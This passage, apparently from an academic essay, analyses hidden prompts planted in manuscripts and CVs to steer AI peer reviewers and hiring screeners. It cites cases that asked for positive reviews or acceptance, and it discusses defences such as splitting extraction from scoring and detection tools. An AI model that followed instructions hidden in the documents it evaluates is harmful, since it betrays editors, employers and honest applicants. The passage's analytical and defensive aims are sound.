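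In peer review, experts decide whether a paper deserves publication, and some now use language models to help. Some researchers have tried to exploit this by hiding text for the models in their manuscripts. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, lists 18 such papers. The hidden text asked only for a positive review in ten papers, asked the model to recommend acceptance in three, asked for both in two, and supplied points to praise in three. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) reports tests in which hidden instructions manipulated models used for reviewing.

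The 18 papers are evidence of attempts, but they don't show that anyone got an undeserved acceptance. Hidden text has no effect on a reviewer who reads the paper herself, and an editor normally sees several reviews. The tests show that manipulation is possible but can't measure how often it works in practice.

A job applicant could hide text in a CV in the same way. Pagan and colleagues tested ordinary letters, so their results don't show how a screening model would respond to hidden text. Conditions are more favourable to the applicant than in peer review, because the CV may have no human reader at the first stage. The positions in the pymetrics data attracted an average of 2,404 applications each, too many for employers to read. But an applicant who got through would usually be interviewed by a person.

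Site owners were hiding white text from readers long before language models, and some now write pages to influence a search engine's AI-generated answers. People can also be talked into acting against their own interests, as in the British payment scams, but the criminal in those cases has to win the customer's trust. A human reviewer who found a note telling her to praise a paper would know the author had written it and would probably think less of the paper.

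An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV tries to replace the scoring rule, whereas ordinary gaming changes the facts that the rule takes into account. The argument that the two differ only in degree is therefore weakest here. Raising the cut-off or choosing features that are harder to fake won't help if the model stops applying them. The employer has to prevent the model from following instructions in the applicant's text. One system could extract specified facts from the CV, such as years of experience, and pass only those to a separate scoring formula. An applicant could still cause the first system to extract false facts, but could not change how the formula scores them.

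Hidden instructions are easier to punish than most gaming because people rarely conceal a message to an AI reviewer by accident, so the message is good evidence of intent. Software can compare the text a model receives with what a reader would see on the page, and researchers have begun to build detectors, including PhantomLint. An employer who finds a hidden message can reject the application or ask the applicant to explain it.
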